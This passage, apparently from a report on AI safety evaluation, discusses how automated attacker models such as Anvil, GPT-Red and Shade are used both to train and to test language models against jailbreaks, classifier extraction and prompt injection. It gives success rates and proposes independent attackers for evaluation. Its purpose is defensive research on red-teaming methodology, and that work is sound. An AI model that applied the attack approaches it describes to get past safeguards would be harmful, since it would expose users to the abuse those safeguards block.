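| Requests Anvil needed for half of its sessions to succeed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

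On the replay test, the updates appear to have almost solved the problem. Against the live attacker, they made a successful attack about three to three and a half times as expensive. In real traffic, the success rate fell by a little over half for Opus 5 and to zero for Fable 5.1. These measures have different units and partly cover different models, but they show that attacks can still succeed against a model with a near-perfect replay score.

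The real traffic is an especially useful test because Anthropic didn't build or choose the attackers. The improvement on this traffic is some evidence that the classifiers learned to recognise more than Anvil's usual attacks. But it isn't conclusive, because Anthropic also strengthened its defences in other ways during the same period and doesn't attribute all of the improvement to Anvil.

Training on Anvil's attacks alone might miss some strategies that people use. Claude sorted samples of human and Anvil attacks on the biological weapons classifiers into 54 strategies. Of these, 30 appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample, and 6 only in Anvil's. Training a classifier only on Anvil's sample would therefore have covered 30 of the 48 human strategies. The 18 human-only strategies had a median rating of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those unique to Anvil, so they may have been less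 dangerous on average, though a criminal would need only one very effective strategy among them.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic at least disclose that they use the same attackers to train and test their models, which lets readers discount the scores. Such disclosure is far from standard even for ordinary benchmarks. In *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that readers need to know how much of a test was in a model's training data, which outsiders can't measure without access to that data. They found that developers reported this for only 9 of 30 models.

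Overlap between training and testing is harder to define for attackers than for questions, because a target may not have been trained on any of the attacks in the test but still have been trained on many others from the same attacker or a related one. A useful disclosure would name every attacker that supplied training data or helped the developer choose between versions of the target, and explain how each is related to the attacker used in the test.

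*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan used its own trained attacker, Shade, against the Beam model on 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. Shade wrote an injection for one point in each session, and the target continued from there. Because Shade had trained against Claude models, the report advises caution when comparing results between models.

Training Shade to attack Claude may make Claude look less robust than an equally robust rival, while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks may make GPT-5.6 look more robust. If an attacker and a target have both trained against each other, the direction of the bias may depend on which trained last.

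Shade's training also drew on techniques from Gray Swan's public contests, and Gray Swan's contest partners gave each developer the attacks that had succeeded against its models. A developer that trained its model on those attacks would have prepared it for some of Shade's techniques without using Shade.

### The case for using one attacker twice

A developer has good reasons to use the strongest available attacker for both training and testing. A developer who keeps it out of training knowingly leaves weaknesses in a product that millions of people use. Testing with a weaker attacker would miss weaknesses and give a low ASR for that reason alone. GPT-Red found far more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than GPT-5.5 did, so GPT-5.5 would have been a poor substitute.

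A successful attack by GPT-Red still shows a real weakness in GPT-5.6, even though the model has trained on GPT-Red's attacks. This overlap between training and testing mainly undermines conclusions drawn from the attacks that fail.

These arguments justify testing GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, but not relying on GPT-Red alone. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can supply a second, independent attacker of similar strength. If one exists, there is no good reason to leave it out, though a low score from a much weaker attacker adds little evidence.

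A developer without a second attacker could at least keep training the first one after the target's training ends. OpenAI, for example, could freeze GPT-5.6, train GPT-Red against it for a while longer, and then run the test. Training against one fixed target tends to make an attacker narrow, but this matters less when that target is the only one under test. The result would show whether GPT-5.6 still resists GPT-Red after this extra training.

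### An attacker that the target hasn't met

The most convincing test would use an attacker that someone other than the target's developer built from a different model. An outside evaluator would control the test and run the attacker against both the old and new targets. The results would supply the second row of the table at the start of this section. The target's developer would not see the attacks or scores until the final version was ready. The attacker would also need to succeed often against the old target, because otherwise its failures against the new one could just mean that it is weak.

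Such an attacker may not need special training. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model from Google, and targets became less resistant as the attacker became stronger. A ready-made database of strategies helped a weaker attacker more than a stronger one. An attacker that depends less on known strategies is useful for an independent test because it is less likely to repeat attacks the target has already been trained against.

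An attacker trained against a robust target may have nothing to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, describes an attempt to use PISmith, a method that trains attackers by reinforcement learning. Against most of the defended models, the attacker never earned any reward. *RAISED* does not count this as evidence of robustness, because the training had failed. Training the attacker against weaker targets first might help.

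Outsiders also can't easily build an attacker as strong as Anvil from the public versions of Claude. When Anthropic left the safeguards on for Anvil's attacker model, the safeguards blocked 97% of its sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Evaluators without special access can still use an open model, as AI4I did with Qwen, so a modest version of the design is already practical.

Public tests of GPT-5.6 and its successors seem to fall short of the full design. The most relevant outside result for GPT-5.6 comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

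This shows that outside testers could quickly find serious weaknesses in a model that had also undergone a very large automated search for jailbreaks. The result is consistent with the low attack success rates for prompt injection, because GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and resistance to one type of attack doesn't necessarily carry over to the other.

Outside researchers ran the SEA benchmark on GPT-6 with an attacker other than GPT-Red. But that attacker was also an OpenAI model, and SEA tests resistance to scams, so its results can't show how much training on GPT-Red's attacks distorted GPT-5.6's score.

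An independent attacker also becomes less independent each time a developer uses its findings to improve the target. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and UK government testers attacked several versions of the company's classifiers, before and after release, and how their findings helped Anthropic strengthen those classifiers. Once a developer has fixed the weaknesses an evaluator found, repeating the same attacks can confirm the fixes but is no longer a held-out test.

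Keeping successful attacks secret would preserve the test but leave users exposed to those attacks. A better compromise is for the evaluator to share every successful attack with the target's developer, keep the attacker model private, and train it further before testing the target's next version.
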